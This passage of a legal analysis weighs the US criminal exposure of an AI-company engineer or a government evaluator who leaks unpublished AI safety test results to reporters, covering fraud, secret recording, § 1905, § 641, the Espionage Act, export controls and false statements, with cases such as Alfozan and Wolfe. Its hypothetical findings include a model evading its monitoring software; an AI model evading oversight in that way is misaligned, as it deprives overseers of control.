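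The case for the prosecution begins with *Carpenter v. United States* (1987). R. Foster Winans, who wrote an influential stock market column for the *Wall Street Journal*, had told two brokers in advance what it would say so that they could trade on it. The Supreme Court upheld the resulting fraud convictions. It held that the *Journal*'s unpublished material was its property, and that the newspaper had lost the exclusive use of it even if it had lost no money. Winans had deceived the newspaper by pretending to protect its confidences while passing them on. The engineer in act B has also promised to protect confidential business information, and keeps drawing a salary while disclosing it. A prosecutor would not have to prove that the memo was a trade secret.

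However, Winans took part in a plan to make money, and the justices compared his conduct to embezzlement, which they described as taking entrusted property for one's own use. The wire fraud statute does not say that the defendant must profit personally. But an engineer who gives a memo to a reporter for free has done something closer to breaking a promise, and it is difficult to see that as obtaining the developer's property in the way an embezzler does.

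The Supreme Court has since limited what counts as property. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), a case about a rigged construction contract in Buffalo, the justices unanimously rejected the prosecutors' theory that it is fraud to deprive someone of information they need to make economic decisions. They confined the fraud laws to traditional property interests. The decision did not overrule *Carpenter*, but it helps the engineer against a prosecutor who argues that the developer lost its right to decide when and how to announce a flaw, because that argument is about control over a decision and the developer still has the test results.

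The Second Circuit went further in 2025, when it threw out the conviction of Nathaniel Chastain, a manager at the digital art marketplace OpenSea who had bought artworks before the company featured them on its homepage. It did so because the jury instructions would have allowed a guilty verdict even if the confidential information had no commercial value to OpenSea. Under this approach, the engineer could argue, as in a trade secret case, that the bare fact of a failed safety test has little commercial value. That argument would fail for the training method in act C, so the engineer would have to argue mainly that there was no scheme to obtain the method for anyone's use.

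The Supreme Court also held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that a person who lies to induce a transaction can commit fraud without intending to cause the victim a net financial loss. An engineer who got the memo by falsely claiming to need it for a safety review would therefore be at more risk than one who already had it, because the lie is the kind of deception that an ordinary leak lacks.

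The most useful precedent for the government evaluator is *United States v. Blaszczak*. David Blaszczak, a consultant and former official at the agency that runs Medicare, obtained the agency's confidential plans for payment rates and passed them to hedge funds. The Second Circuit first upheld the fraud convictions, then reversed itself in December 2022, after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider and the Justice Department changed its position. It held that an agency's confidential regulatory plans are not its property under fraud law. An evaluator's unclassified conclusions about a model look similar, but the decision does not bind courts in California or Washington, and any trade secrets the developer shared with the evaluators could still be its property.

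Prosecutors can also charge fraud on the theory that an employee deprived an employer of "honest services". Since *Skilling v. United States* (2010), that theory has covered only bribes and kickbacks, so it doesn't apply to an unpaid source. Winans, Blaszczak and Chastain all took part in schemes to profit, so the decisions in their cases don't directly settle whether someone who only wants to inform the public commits fraud. Still, the wire fraud theory looks weak for an unpaid leak of test results.

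### Recording a meeting one attends

Act D, the secret recording, may be lawful under federal law but a crime in California. The federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2511 (*Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited*, 2023), forbids intentionally intercepting a conversation, or using or trying to use a device to do so. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. But under an exception known as one-party consent, a private person may record a conversation if they take part in it or have the consent of one participant. An engineer who secretly records a meeting they are openly attending therefore usually commits no federal offence.

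One-party consent does not protect a recording made "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act". Courts have generally required a wrongful purpose beyond the recording itself. A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract, so breaking a confidentiality agreement would not normally qualify. Disclosing a trade secret might, because it is itself a tort. An engineer who recorded a meeting about the training method in order to publish it could therefore lose the protection. Recording managers discussing a failed safety test would be much safer.

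*Section 632* of the California Penal Code (2024) makes it a crime to intentionally record a confidential communication without the consent of all parties. The offence carries a fine of up to $2,500 and up to a year in a county jail, or time in state prison. An engineer commits the crime by making the recording, whether or not a reporter ever hears it.

Under the test from *Flanagan v. Flanagan*, a conversation is confidential if a party reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it, according to Akin Gump's *California Supreme Court Increases Privacy Protections for Covered Cellular Communications*. A closed meeting of six people would almost certainly qualify. A company-wide meeting that the developer announces it is recording probably would not, since § 632 excludes situations where people may reasonably expect a recording. A separate provision, § 632.7, covers mobile and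 cordless phone calls. The California Supreme Court has held that it applies to the people on the call as well as outsiders, according to the law firm Paul Hastings.

California lets a participant record a conversation secretly to gather evidence of another participant's extortion, kidnapping, bribery or violent felony, but not of dangerous behaviour by an AI model. Calling in from a state that requires only one party's consent does not necessarily avoid California's requirement that all parties consent. In a 2006 civil case, the California Supreme Court applied that requirement to a brokerage in Georgia that had recorded calls with clients in California.

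| What the engineer does in California | Federal law (§ 2511) | California law (§ 632) |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly records a closed meeting they attend | Usually lawful | Probably a crime |
| Secretly records a meeting the company has announced it is recording | Usually lawful | Probably lawful |
| Leaves a phone recording after leaving the room | A crime, unless someone still there agreed | Probably a crime |
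| Hides a device in a room where they attend no meetings | A crime, unless a participant agreed | Probably a crime |
| Copies the company's own recording | Not an interception | Not a recording offence, but § 502 may cover the copying |

Federal law makes it a separate offence to disclose the contents of a conversation while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone illegally intercepted it. That would apply if the engineer gave a reporter audio from a hidden device, but not if the federal one-party rule allowed the recording, even if making it was a crime in California.

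### The charge against Abdulrahman Alfozan

Federal prosecutors are using § 2511 against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national and US permanent resident who joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recording device on 30 September 2026 in an executive conference room in San Francisco, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The complaint alleges that Alfozan had no authority to enter the room or attend its meetings. It also describes chatbot prompts about capturing audio and encrypting a memory card, sent from an account associated with his wife, according to the L.A. Times article *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026).

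FBI agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and a grand jury indicted him on 27 October. The indictment accuses him of intentionally using a device to intercept conversations about OpenAI's business operations, according to World Journal's *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴*. This wording follows a part of § 2511 that covers bugging a business or gathering information about one. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a $250,000 fine and three years of supervised release.

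Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. William Pernik, his lawyer at the time of the arrest, denied suggestions of foreign subterfuge and stressed that Alfozan was charged under a recording statute, not with acting as a foreign agent. The defence later said in a filing that Alfozan "has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government", according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Prosecutors replied that he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with that government while recording dozens of meetings, many about "what may be trade secrets".

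On 24 November Magistrate Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with a GPS ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The week before, prosecutors had told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. At the hearing they said they had found 540 recordings on one device and trade secret material on his computer. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027 before Judge Vince Chhabria, who also presided over the Ding trial, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

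Prosecutors do not allege that Alfozan disclosed anything to the press. The complaint did not explain what he meant to do with any recordings, according to *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel. Neither the charge nor the later filings, as the press has described them, mention a journalist.

The case still matters to a source because the charge does not depend on who was meant to receive the recordings. Prosecutors can seek a conviction without proving that Alfozan took a trade secret, worked for a government or hoped to make money. An engineer who hid the same device in the same room to show the public that executives were ignoring a failed safety test could face the same charge and maximum sentence. The good motive might persuade a prosecutor not to bring the case, or a judge to be lenient,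 but it is not a defence under § 2511. If the engineer had instead taken part in the meeting and secretly recorded it on a phone, federal law would probably have allowed it, and the main risk would have been a charge under California law.

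## Disclosure crimes that cover unclassified government information

Anyone can be charged with trade secret theft, computer misuse, fraud or secret recording, but a government evaluator can also face further charges. Congress has made it a crime for officials to reveal many kinds of information they learn at work, even if it isn't classified. It has also passed laws protecting national defence information that don't require the information to be classified.

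### Officials who reveal a company's information

The charge that fits the evaluator best is 18 U.S.C. § 1905, often called the Trade Secrets Act, though it covers much more than trade secrets. A federal officer or employee commits the offence by disclosing, in any way "not authorized by law", information about a company's trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work, apparatus or finances. The official must have learned it through the job, from an examination the agency carried out, or from a report that someone filed with the agency. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the information was valuable, that anyone stood to gain from it or that the company was harmed. A convicted official faces up to one year in prison and must be removed from the job.

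The evaluator can commit a crime just by describing a finding to a reporter in conversation (act A), though the engineer would probably not be committing a crime by doing the same.

The list of protected subjects is old and loosely worded. In *CNA Financial v. Donovan* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington read it as covering practically any commercial or financial data that officials collect. A training method is plainly a process. The evaluator's finding that a model evaded its monitoring software is a less clear case. It describes how a product behaves, and a defence lawyer could argue that behaviour is neither a process nor an apparatus. The prosecutor would reply that § 1905 extends to what an agency learns from its own examinations. The prosecutor probably has the better argument if the evaluator names the developer. An evaluator who said only that several unnamed models had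 evaded their monitors would have a stronger defence, because the information must concern a particular person or firm.

In *United States v. Wallington* (1989), a case about a customs officer who passed on the results of background checks, the Fifth Circuit held that the official must also at least know that a law, regulation or agency policy forbids the disclosure. While CAISI was publishing assessments, an evaluator might have claimed to believe that a finding was fit for release. That claim became much harder to make after June 2026, when administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing them.

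Most contractors fall outside § 1905 because they are not officers or employees of the United States. It does cover some people on loan to an agency, including university researchers who come under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Former officials can also argue that they fall outside the statute, since it applies to someone "being" an officer or employee.

Prosecutors rarely use § 1905, but it can still hurt an official who is never charged, because a disclosure that a statute specifically prohibits may lose whistleblower protection. The Supreme Court addressed this issue in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015).

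### Information as stolen government property

A second statute, 18 U.S.C. § 641, punishes anyone, including contractors, who steals a "record" or "thing of value" belonging to the United States, converts it to their own or another person's use, or conveys it without authority. The maximum sentence is 10 years in prison, or one year if the property is worth $1,000 or less. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether information by itself is a thing of value.

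The leading case in prosecutors' favor is *United States v. Girard* (1979). Girard, a former agent of the Drug Enforcement Administration, offered, for $500 a name, to find out whether anyone in a planned marijuana-smuggling operation was a government informant. A current agent looked up the names in the agency's files. The Second Circuit upheld both men's convictions, holding that the contents of a government record can be a thing of value even if nobody takes the paper.

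The Ninth Circuit took the opposite view in *United States v. Tobias* (1988). Michael Tobias, a Navy radioman, took cards used for coded communications and tried to sell them. The court upheld his conviction because the cards were physical objects, but said that § 641 does not cover intangible goods such as classified information. The judges were partly concerned about free speech, since officials could commit theft by repeating almost anything they heard at work if all government information were property.

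The outcome could therefore depend on where the evaluator works. NIST, the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, has its main campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland. Appeals from there go to the Fourth Circuit, which agreed with *Girard* in *United States v. Fowler* (1991). But an evaluator in San Francisco could rely on *Tobias*.

Even in Maryland, the prosecutor would have to show that the finding had value to the government as property. The Second Circuit has become more doubtful of such claims. In *Blaszczak*, it threw out the § 641 convictions along with the fraud convictions because the Medicare agency's regulatory plans were not a thing of value in the required sense. An agency's conclusion that a model is dangerous looks more like a regulatory plan than like a list of informants that criminals would pay for. The prosecutor could use the cost of running the tests to price the results,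 though that cost is a better measure of the whole evaluation than of a single sentence reporting its outcome.

Justice Department policy also favours the source. An archived manual for prosecutors calls a § 641 charge inappropriate when the property is government information, the defendant got or used it primarily to inform the public, and did not get it by wiretapping, intercepting mail, breaking in or trespassing. The manual describes the policy as a protection for whistleblowers. The policy does not bind courts, and defendants cannot enforce it.

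The department has treated some press sources more harshly. Jonathan Randel, an intelligence analyst at the Drug Enforcement Administration in Atlanta, gave *The Times* of London unclassified information from the agency's files about Michael Ashcroft, then treasurer of Britain's Conservative Party. Prosecutors charged Randel with many offences. He pleaded guilty to one count under § 641 and received a year in prison in 2003. The case is the nearest precedent for prosecuting an evaluator who gives the press an unclassified finding, but because Randel pleaded guilty, no appeals court reviewed the prosecution's legal theory.

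### Leaks of bank reports and tax returns

Two better-known sources went to prison for disclosing unclassified records that Congress had protected by name.

Natalie Edwards was a senior adviser at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury bureau that collects suspicious activity reports. Banks file these reports to warn the government about transactions that may involve crime, and federal law forbids officials to disclose them except as their duties require. Between 2017 and her arrest in October 2018, Edwards gave a BuzzFeed News reporter thousands of files, including reports on people under investigation over Russian interference in the 2016 election. She said she was exposing wrongdoing and had first complained through official channels. In January 2020 she pleaded guilty to conspiring to disclose the reports, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. In June 2021 a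 judge sentenced her to six months in prison.

While working as a contractor for the Internal Revenue Service, Charles Littlejohn took Donald Trump's tax returns and gave them to *The New York Times*. He then gave ProPublica tax data on thousands of the country's wealthiest people. He designed his database searches to avoid attracting attention and moved the data out through a private website. In October 2023 he pleaded guilty to one count of disclosing tax returns without authorisation. In January 2024 Judge Ana Reyes sentenced him to five years in prison, the maximum sentence and far more than the federal sentencing guidelines recommended.

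Both news organisations treated the material as important to the public, but that was no defence for either source. Congress can close the gap that § 1905 leaves by expressly covering an agency's contractors, as the tax statute in Littlejohn's case does.

Neither statute helps a prosecutor in an AI case, because Congress has not protected a model's test results as it has tax returns and bank reports. The prosecutor would have to rely on § 1905, which carries a maximum sentence of one year, or on the disputed reading of § 641. Leaking a single memo about a company's model would also harm privacy much less than leaking tax data on thousands of individuals, which would matter at sentencing. The two cases are better evidence that prosecutors will pursue an idealistic source than of the sentence an evaluator might get.

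### Test results held by CAISI

CAISI's files contain both the developer's secrets, which § 1905 protects, and the conclusions of CAISI's own staff, which § 641 protects.

| What a CAISI employee gives the reporter | § 1905 | § 641 |
|---|---|---|
| Act A: a spoken description of CAISI's finding | Probably an offence if it identifies the developer | Arguable in Maryland, but not in California |
| Act B: CAISI's own memo of results | Probably an offence | Strongest for a printed government copy; for an emailed copy, it depends on the court |
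| Act C: a memo with the developer's training method | Almost certainly an offence | Less certain, because the method belongs to the developer even if the copy is a government record |

A contractor who runs the same tests faces much less risk under § 1905 but has no special protection from § 641. Neither charge looks strong against a contractor in California who speaks to a reporter without handing over documents.

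Another offence can apply depending on how the government received the information. If a developer reports a weakness in its model to the Department of Homeland Security under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act, an official who knowingly discloses the protected report faces up to a year in prison and removal from office, similar to the penalties under § 1905.

Most of this law does not apply to the engineer at the developer. Section 1905 does not cover private employees, and § 641 applies only if the engineer hands over something that belongs to the United States, such as a report that CAISI sent back to the company.

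### Whether the Espionage Act covers unclassified findings

The Espionage Act could apply to both of them. Its main provision on leaks, 18 U.S.C. § 793, has separate subsections for people who hold national defense information lawfully and people who hold it without authorisation. Both commit a crime if they wilfully give it to someone "not entitled to receive it", or wilfully keep it instead of handing it over to an official entitled to it. The maximum sentence is 10 years per count. Congress did not mention classification in § 793, though it did in § 798, a neighbouring provision on codes and communications intelligence. The prosecutor therefore need not prove that the information was classified, and the fact that it was unclassified is not in itself a defence.

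The required state of mind depends on whether the source hands over a document. For a document relating to the national defence, wilfulness is enough. For "information", the source must also have had reason to believe that it could be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. A source who only talks therefore has an extra defence, but can still be prosecuted. Stephen Kim, a State Department contractor accused of leaking to a Fox News reporter, argued that the Act appeared to cover only tangible items. A federal court rejected his motions to dismiss the charges, as Aftergood (2011) reported in *Court Denies Motions to Dismiss Kim Leak Case*. Kim later pleaded guilty.

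The Supreme Court interpreted "national defense" broadly in *Gorin v. United States* (1941). Mihail Gorin, a Soviet citizen who ran a travel agency's office in Los Angeles, had paid a civilian investigator in US naval intelligence for reports on Japanese people on the West Coast. Many of the reports described the movements of private individuals. The Court upheld the convictions, holding that national defense includes the armed forces and "the related activities of national preparedness". It rejected the argument that the law was too vague, because the provisions at issue required bad faith, meaning intent or reason to believe that the information would hurt the United States or help another country.

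A model's ability to break into military networks would easily count under that definition. Its ability to evade a developer's monitoring software might count too if the armed forces were using the model.

*United States v. Heine* (1945) narrowed the law in a way that greatly helps the engineer. Edmund Heine had gathered information on the American aircraft industry for a German company, using newspapers, technical journals, letters from manufacturers, exhibits at the New York World's Fair and conversations with one or two factory employees. The Second Circuit reversed his espionage conviction. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that people could lawfully send abroad anything they could lawfully publish throughout the United States. He left it to the armed services to decide what needed protection, and treated their failure to suppress information as a form of consent to its circulation.

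Later courts turned Hand's reasoning into a requirement that the government hold the information closely. One did so in the case of Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, two private citizens and former officials of the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, who were charged with receiving and disclosing national defense information. The Federation of American Scientists called their coming trial unprecedented (FAS, 2007). Judge T.S. Ellis ruled that prosecutors would have to prove that the government closely held the information and that its disclosure could damage the United States or help its enemies. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2009. It remains a warning that the Act can reach people who never worked for the government, although the information in this case came from officials.

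The closely held requirement should protect the engineer in most cases, because the developer, not the government, is keeping the finding secret. Heine used sources open to anyone willing to look, whereas the engineer has promised to keep quiet. But Hand asked what the armed services had tried to withhold, not what manufacturers had. Courts also have no clear way to decide whether the reporter was "entitled" to an unclassified finding. For classified documents they rely on the classification rules, and a company's confidentiality policy is a poor substitute.

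The protection weakens as developers work more closely with the government. Some engineers hold security clearances and adapt models for military customers, and their results may already be classified. Under the voluntary framework for early access, officials might also ask a developer to withhold a finding about a model's cyber capabilities. A prosecutor could then argue that the government was guarding the finding through the developer. That argument is untested, and wilfulness would be hard to prove against an engineer who had not been told about the request.

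An evaluator has less protection, because CAISI does restrict access to its findings and describes some of its work as national security testing. The case still looks difficult to prosecute, though frightening to defend, because a prosecutor would have to prove that the evaluator knew the disclosure was unlawful. Marking the memo as controlled unclassified information would show that the agency wanted it handled carefully, but also that nobody had classified it.

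If the agency classified the results a week after the conversation, the new label would not change what the evaluator knew when speaking. But an evaluator who still had a copy at home and after that refused to return it, or gave it to a second reporter, could face a charge for that later conduct.

Giving information to the press rather than to a foreign government is no defence. Samuel Loring Morison, a civilian analyst for naval intelligence, gave *Jane's Defence Weekly* three satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction. He worked part-time for the magazine's publisher and hoped for a full-time job there. A jury convicted him under § 793 and § 641 in 1985, and he was sentenced to two years in prison. On appeal, Morison argued that Congress had meant the Espionage Act for spies, but the Fourth Circuit disagreed and upheld the convictions in 1988. President Clinton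 pardoned him in 2001. The photographs were classified and marked as such, so the court did not have to decide how the Act applies to unclassified material.

A source's good motive may be relevant to intent. Thomas Drake, a National Security Agency official who had been in contact with a newspaper reporter, faced charges of unlawfully keeping protected information. FAS's *Court Hears Pre-Trial Motions in Thomas Drake Leak Case* reports that the judge allowed pretrial evidence that Drake had acted as a whistleblower, because prosecutors had to prove specific intent to break the law. The judge also let the defence introduce newspaper articles over the prosecution's objections. Prosecutors dropped the Espionage Act charges in 2011, and Drake pleaded guilty to misdemeanour computer misuse.

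### The press-leak charges of 2026

Prosecutors have recently made little use of the theory that § 793 covers unclassified information. In 2026 they used the Espionage Act against Aurelio Perez-Lugones, Courtney Williams, Ian Brinksman and James Comey over alleged leaks to journalists, and in each case they say or imply that the information was classified. None of the cases concerns AI.

In January, a grand jury indicted Perez-Lugones, a systems engineer for a government contractor, on five counts of transmitting national defense information and one of retaining it. According to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Indicted on Unlawful Transmission and Retention of Classified National Defense*, agents found papers marked "SECRET" in his basement and in a lunch box in his car. Prosecutors allege that he printed or copied reports at a secure facility, took them home and passed them to a reporter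 who contributed to at least five articles. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *DOD contractor charged with leaking classified documents to reporter* (2026) identifies him as probably the first person charged over a press leak in Trump's second term.

The charges against Courtney Williams are closer to those that a safety source might face, because her story was mainly about misconduct. She had worked for the Army's Delta Force until 2016 and told the journalist Seth Harp about sexual harassment and discrimination there. Harp quoted her by name in a book and an article in 2025. *Army veteran charged under Espionage Act for sharing classified details* (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2026) reports that a grand jury indicted her on 8 April 2026 on four counts under § 793(d), which covers people who hold the information lawfully. Prosecutors accuse her of revealing tactics and unit members' names,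 but have not charged her over the harassment allegations. A magistrate judge ordered house arrest until trial.

Critics doubt that secrecy is the real reason for the case. The Freedom of the Press Foundation (2026) complained that the government was vague about which classified information Williams had disclosed and what risk it posed. But prosecutors have unusually direct evidence of what she knew. She had been trained to handle classified information and had signed a nondisclosure agreement covering it. On the day the book came out, she wrote to Harp that she was "concerned about the amount of classified information being disclosed", according to the Justice Department's *Former Army Employee and Top Secret Clearance Holder Arrested and Charged*. Prosecutors would have no comparable evidence against an engineer with no clearance and an unmarked memo. The case is more worrying for an evaluator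 who holds a clearance and talks for hours about a safety finding and the classified programme around it.

Brinksman, a CIA contractor, was arrested on 23 October. The complaint accuses him of transmitting national defense information to his girlfriend, who publishes a newsletter, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026). Much of the evidence comes from logs. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026) reports that investigators matched five classified reports he had opened to five of her articles, and that he was the only person they identified who had viewed all five reports and all five articles. He had also helped edit another article about the Middle East, but investigators found no classified information in it, and the charge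 does not depend on it.

*CIA Contractor Facing Espionage Act Charge Is Out On Bail* (Gosztola, 2026) reports that prosecutors nevertheless cited Brinksman's help with the journalist's articles as a reason to keep him in jail. They also argued that he might sell the secrets he remembered. A magistrate judge ordered his release, and District Judge Anthony Trenga upheld the order. Brinksman must live with his mother, wear a GPS monitor and have no contact with the journalist.

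The case against Comey, the former FBI director, concerns an article from a decade ago. On 5 October 2026 prosecutors filed two Espionage Act counts over an alleged leak of classified information to *The New York Times* on 5 October 2016. Comey denies the charges. His lawyers describe the alleged disclosure as one made "by someone else", according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information* (2026), and note that two earlier investigations ended without charges. (A 2025 case accusing Comey of lying to Congress collapsed when a judge found that the prosecutor had not been lawfully appointed, according to Cooley (2025), the law firm that represented him.)

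The immediate dispute is whether prosecutors charged Comey in time. Most federal crimes have a five-year limit, but a 1950 statute gives prosecutors ten years to bring an "indictment" under § 793. Prosecutors charged Comey with a criminal information, which is a charge that no grand jury has approved, instead of an indictment. Goldsmith (2026), in *DOJ’s Third Effort to Get Comey Is Another Loser*, argues that the information came too late, because the general five-year statute allows either document while the ten-year statute allows only an indictment. The Justice Department replies that the general statute's rule allowing either document also applies to the ten-year period.

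Deese (2026) reports in *Judge grills Comey lawyers on dismissal bid* that, at a hearing on 30 October, Judge Trevor McFadden questioned the defence about its request for dismissal, and prosecutors raised possible later conduct that could allow the case to continue. McFadden had not ruled when Burris wrote *'Obviously a sham'*, and Burris expected an appeal whichever side won. Whatever the outcome, a source whose information might count as national defense information is at risk of prosecution for twice as long as under most other federal charges.

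These four cases suggest that prosecutors prefer the Espionage Act when they can cite classified reports, training and access records. They do not show that a charge over unclassified information would fail. Unlike most AI engineers, all the defendants had held senior government posts or security clearances.

### When the source and the agency disagree about classification

A source can believe everything they told a reporter was unclassified and still be accused of leaking secrets. In the summer of 2026, the Pentagon revoked former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall's eligibility to access classified information. A spokesman said Kendall had disclosed classified information about Air Force One's capabilities to a media outlet. Kendall had spoken on the record about the converted Qatari jet President Trump was using, and told *The New York Times* there had not been enough time for all the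 normal modifications.

Kendall said that he had always been careful and that nobody had told him what he was supposed to have revealed, according to CBS News' *Pentagon revokes security clearance of former Air Force chief*. The Pentagon would not give details or say whether it had referred him for prosecution. (The Justice Department had separately subpoenaed *Times* reporters to find their sources, then withdrew the subpoenas.)

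The Pentagon did not have to prove its accusation to a jury. Since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), courts have generally refused to second-guess decisions about who may see classified information. But in an Espionage Act trial, prosecutors would have to identify the information and prove that it related to the national defence. An evaluator could therefore lose their clearance, and perhaps their career, over a remark that would not support a conviction.

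AI findings seem especially likely to cause such disputes. A developer may publish a general account of how its model evades monitoring, while an agency classifies its own test of the same behaviour. An evaluator who repeats the published account may be unable to prove that it was their only source.

### Export controls and published information

Export controls can also cover unclassified technical information, and a wilful violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 carries up to 20 years in prison. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, exporting controlled technology includes both sending it abroad and releasing it inside the United States to a foreign national without permanent residence or similar protection. That could include a British reporter on a temporary visa in San Francisco.

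Few safety findings are likely to need an export licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful closed models. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. Even that rule would not have covered a memo describing how a model behaved in a test. Disclosing a training method is more likely to require a licence, because the general regulations control some technology for developing listed products, but the lists focus on items such as advanced chips. Most other commercial technology needs a licence only for certain countries, recipients or uses.

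The Commerce regulations do not cover unclassified technology that is available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution. This exclusion extends to material submitted to newspaper editors with the intention that it will become public if they accept it. The exclusion does not expressly require the owner's consent, so a leak can qualify, although it may still be a crime under other laws.

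The exclusion fits a memo that the engineer wants the newspaper to print. It fits less well when the engineer hands over a long technical file to help the reporter understand the story and neither expects most of it to be published. If that file contained controlled technology and the reporter were a foreign national, the engineer could be liable for sharing the unpublished pages. Sharing technical data about weapons would be riskier still, because the State Department controls it separately and takes a narrower view of what counts as public. If an engineer had a transcript in which a model gives detailed help with a missile design, describing the failure would be much safer than handing over the instructions.

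## Leak investigations, false statements and obstruction

A source whose disclosure broke none of these laws can still go to prison for lying about it afterwards. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1001, it is a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the jurisdiction of any branch of the federal government, with a maximum sentence of five years in most cases. The speaker does not have to be under oath. If an engineer describes a failed safety test to a reporter (act A) and then denies having done so to FBI agents (act E), the denial may be the only crime.

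### What makes a denial a crime

The statement must be false, not merely misleading. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a witness who gives a literally true answer does not commit perjury, even if the answer leaves a false impression. Courts have generally applied the same rule to false statements under § 1001. If agents ask whether the engineer gave the memo to a reporter, an engineer who only described it from memory can truthfully say no, but it would be false to say "I never discussed this with the press." Literal truth is a risky defence to rely on, because a jury may decide that the engineer understood the question more broadly.

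The statement must also be material, meaning that it has a natural tendency to influence, or is capable of influencing, the decision of the body that receives it. It need not fool anyone. In *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the jury, not the judge, must decide whether a statement is material. A denial of contact with a reporter could easily influence a leak investigation, for example by leading agents to question someone else.

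The engineer's lawyer might reply that act A was never a crime, so no answer about it could matter to a legitimate criminal investigation. The Justice Department made a related argument in 2020, when it tried to drop its false-statement case against Michael Flynn, Trump's former national security adviser. Judge Emmet Sullivan was sceptical, and Trump pardoned Flynn before the courts settled the point. The argument is even weaker for the engineer, because agents often must ask questions to learn whether a leak involved a trade secret or a stolen file.

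The Justice Department has accepted since 2014 that, to prove wilfulness, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew lying was unlawful, but not that the defendant knew about § 1001. Agents do not have to warn people that lying is unlawful, but they often do, and a defendant who lied after such a warning would struggle to argue that they did not know.

Federal jurisdiction is easy to establish when the FBI conducts the interview. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), a man falsely told the FBI that his wife had been kidnapped. The Supreme Court held that a criminal investigation is a matter within the agency's jurisdiction. Prosecutors do not have to show that the investigation uncovered a crime.

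Until 1998, many federal appeals courts excused a person who simply answered "no" to an accusing question. The Supreme Court ended that exception in *Brogan v. United States*. Federal agents had visited James Brogan, a union officer, at home and asked whether he had taken cash or gifts from a company whose workers the union represented. Brogan said no, but the agents already had company records showing that he had. The Court upheld his conviction, reasoning that Congress had made no exception for simple denials and that the right to remain silent does not include a right to lie. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed with the result but warned that investigators could use the false-statements law to manufacture crimes by asking suspects about things they could already prove.

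That is a realistic danger for a source. By the time agents question the engineer, they may already have the company's logs and the engineer's phone records. If the engineer then falsely answers "no", prosecutors would have a simple false-statement case instead of a difficult trade secrets case. Correcting the answer the next day might persuade prosecutors not to charge the engineer, but it is not a defence under § 1001.

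### The conviction of James Wolfe

The closest precedent for act E is the case of James Wolfe, who was director of security for the Senate intelligence committee for more than 28 years and managed the classified documents it received from the executive branch. In April 2017 the FBI began investigating how classified information had got into a news article, and its agents interviewed Wolfe that December.

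According to the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2018), agents at the interview gave Wolfe a written questionnaire, which warned that lying to the FBI was a crime and cited § 1001. He ticked "no" when asked whether he had had contact with any of the article's three authors. He also denied having professional contact with other reporters, and denied discussing official information with them without permission, "whether classified or unclassified".

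The agents then showed Wolfe photographs of himself with Ali Watkins, a reporter who covered the committee. He admitted that he had lied and had been in a relationship with her, but still denied giving her non-public information or having contact with other reporters. The committee suspended him the same day, according to WNYC's *Former Senate Aide Charged With Lying To FBI About Contacts With Reporters*.

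Prosecutors alleged that Wolfe had been in touch with four reporters. He had used his Senate account to exchange emails with one of the reporters who wrote the article, and he had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Watkins. In October 2017 he used the encrypted app Signal to tell a third reporter that he had served a witness with a subpoena. A week later he told her that the witness would testify in a closed hearing. He offered to be an anonymous source for a fourth reporter.

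The indictment had three counts, all under § 1001. Prosecutors accused Wolfe of lying when he denied contact with reporters, when he denied giving non-public information to Watkins, and when he denied giving it to the reporter he had told about the subpoena.

No count charged Wolfe with disclosing classified information, although prosecutors came close to accusing him of it. They said that he had exchanged 82 text messages with Watkins on the day the committee received a document containing secret and top secret information. Her article of 3 April 2017 then revealed the identity of a man discussed in the document. The count about Watkins referred only to information that was not publicly available.

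Wolfe pleaded guilty to one count in October 2018. According to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Senate Employee Pleads Guilty to False Statements Charge*, he admitted lying about whether he had given reporters "unclassified, but not otherwise publicly-available, information" about the subpoenaed witness. He also admitted lying about his contacts with other reporters. The government dropped the two remaining counts, and he seems never to have admitted the one about Watkins. At his sentencing he said he had "never compromised classified information" (UPI, 2018) and had lied to protect his family, himself and his job.

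Prosecutors asked for two years in prison and Wolfe asked for community service, according to Courthouse News' *Senator Staffer Gets 2 Months for Lying to FBI*. Judge Ketanji Brown Jackson sentenced him to two months in prison, followed by four months of supervised release with 20 hours of community service each month. The Justice Department's *Former U.S. Senate Employee Sentenced to Prison Term on False Statements Charge* also reports a $7,500 fine.

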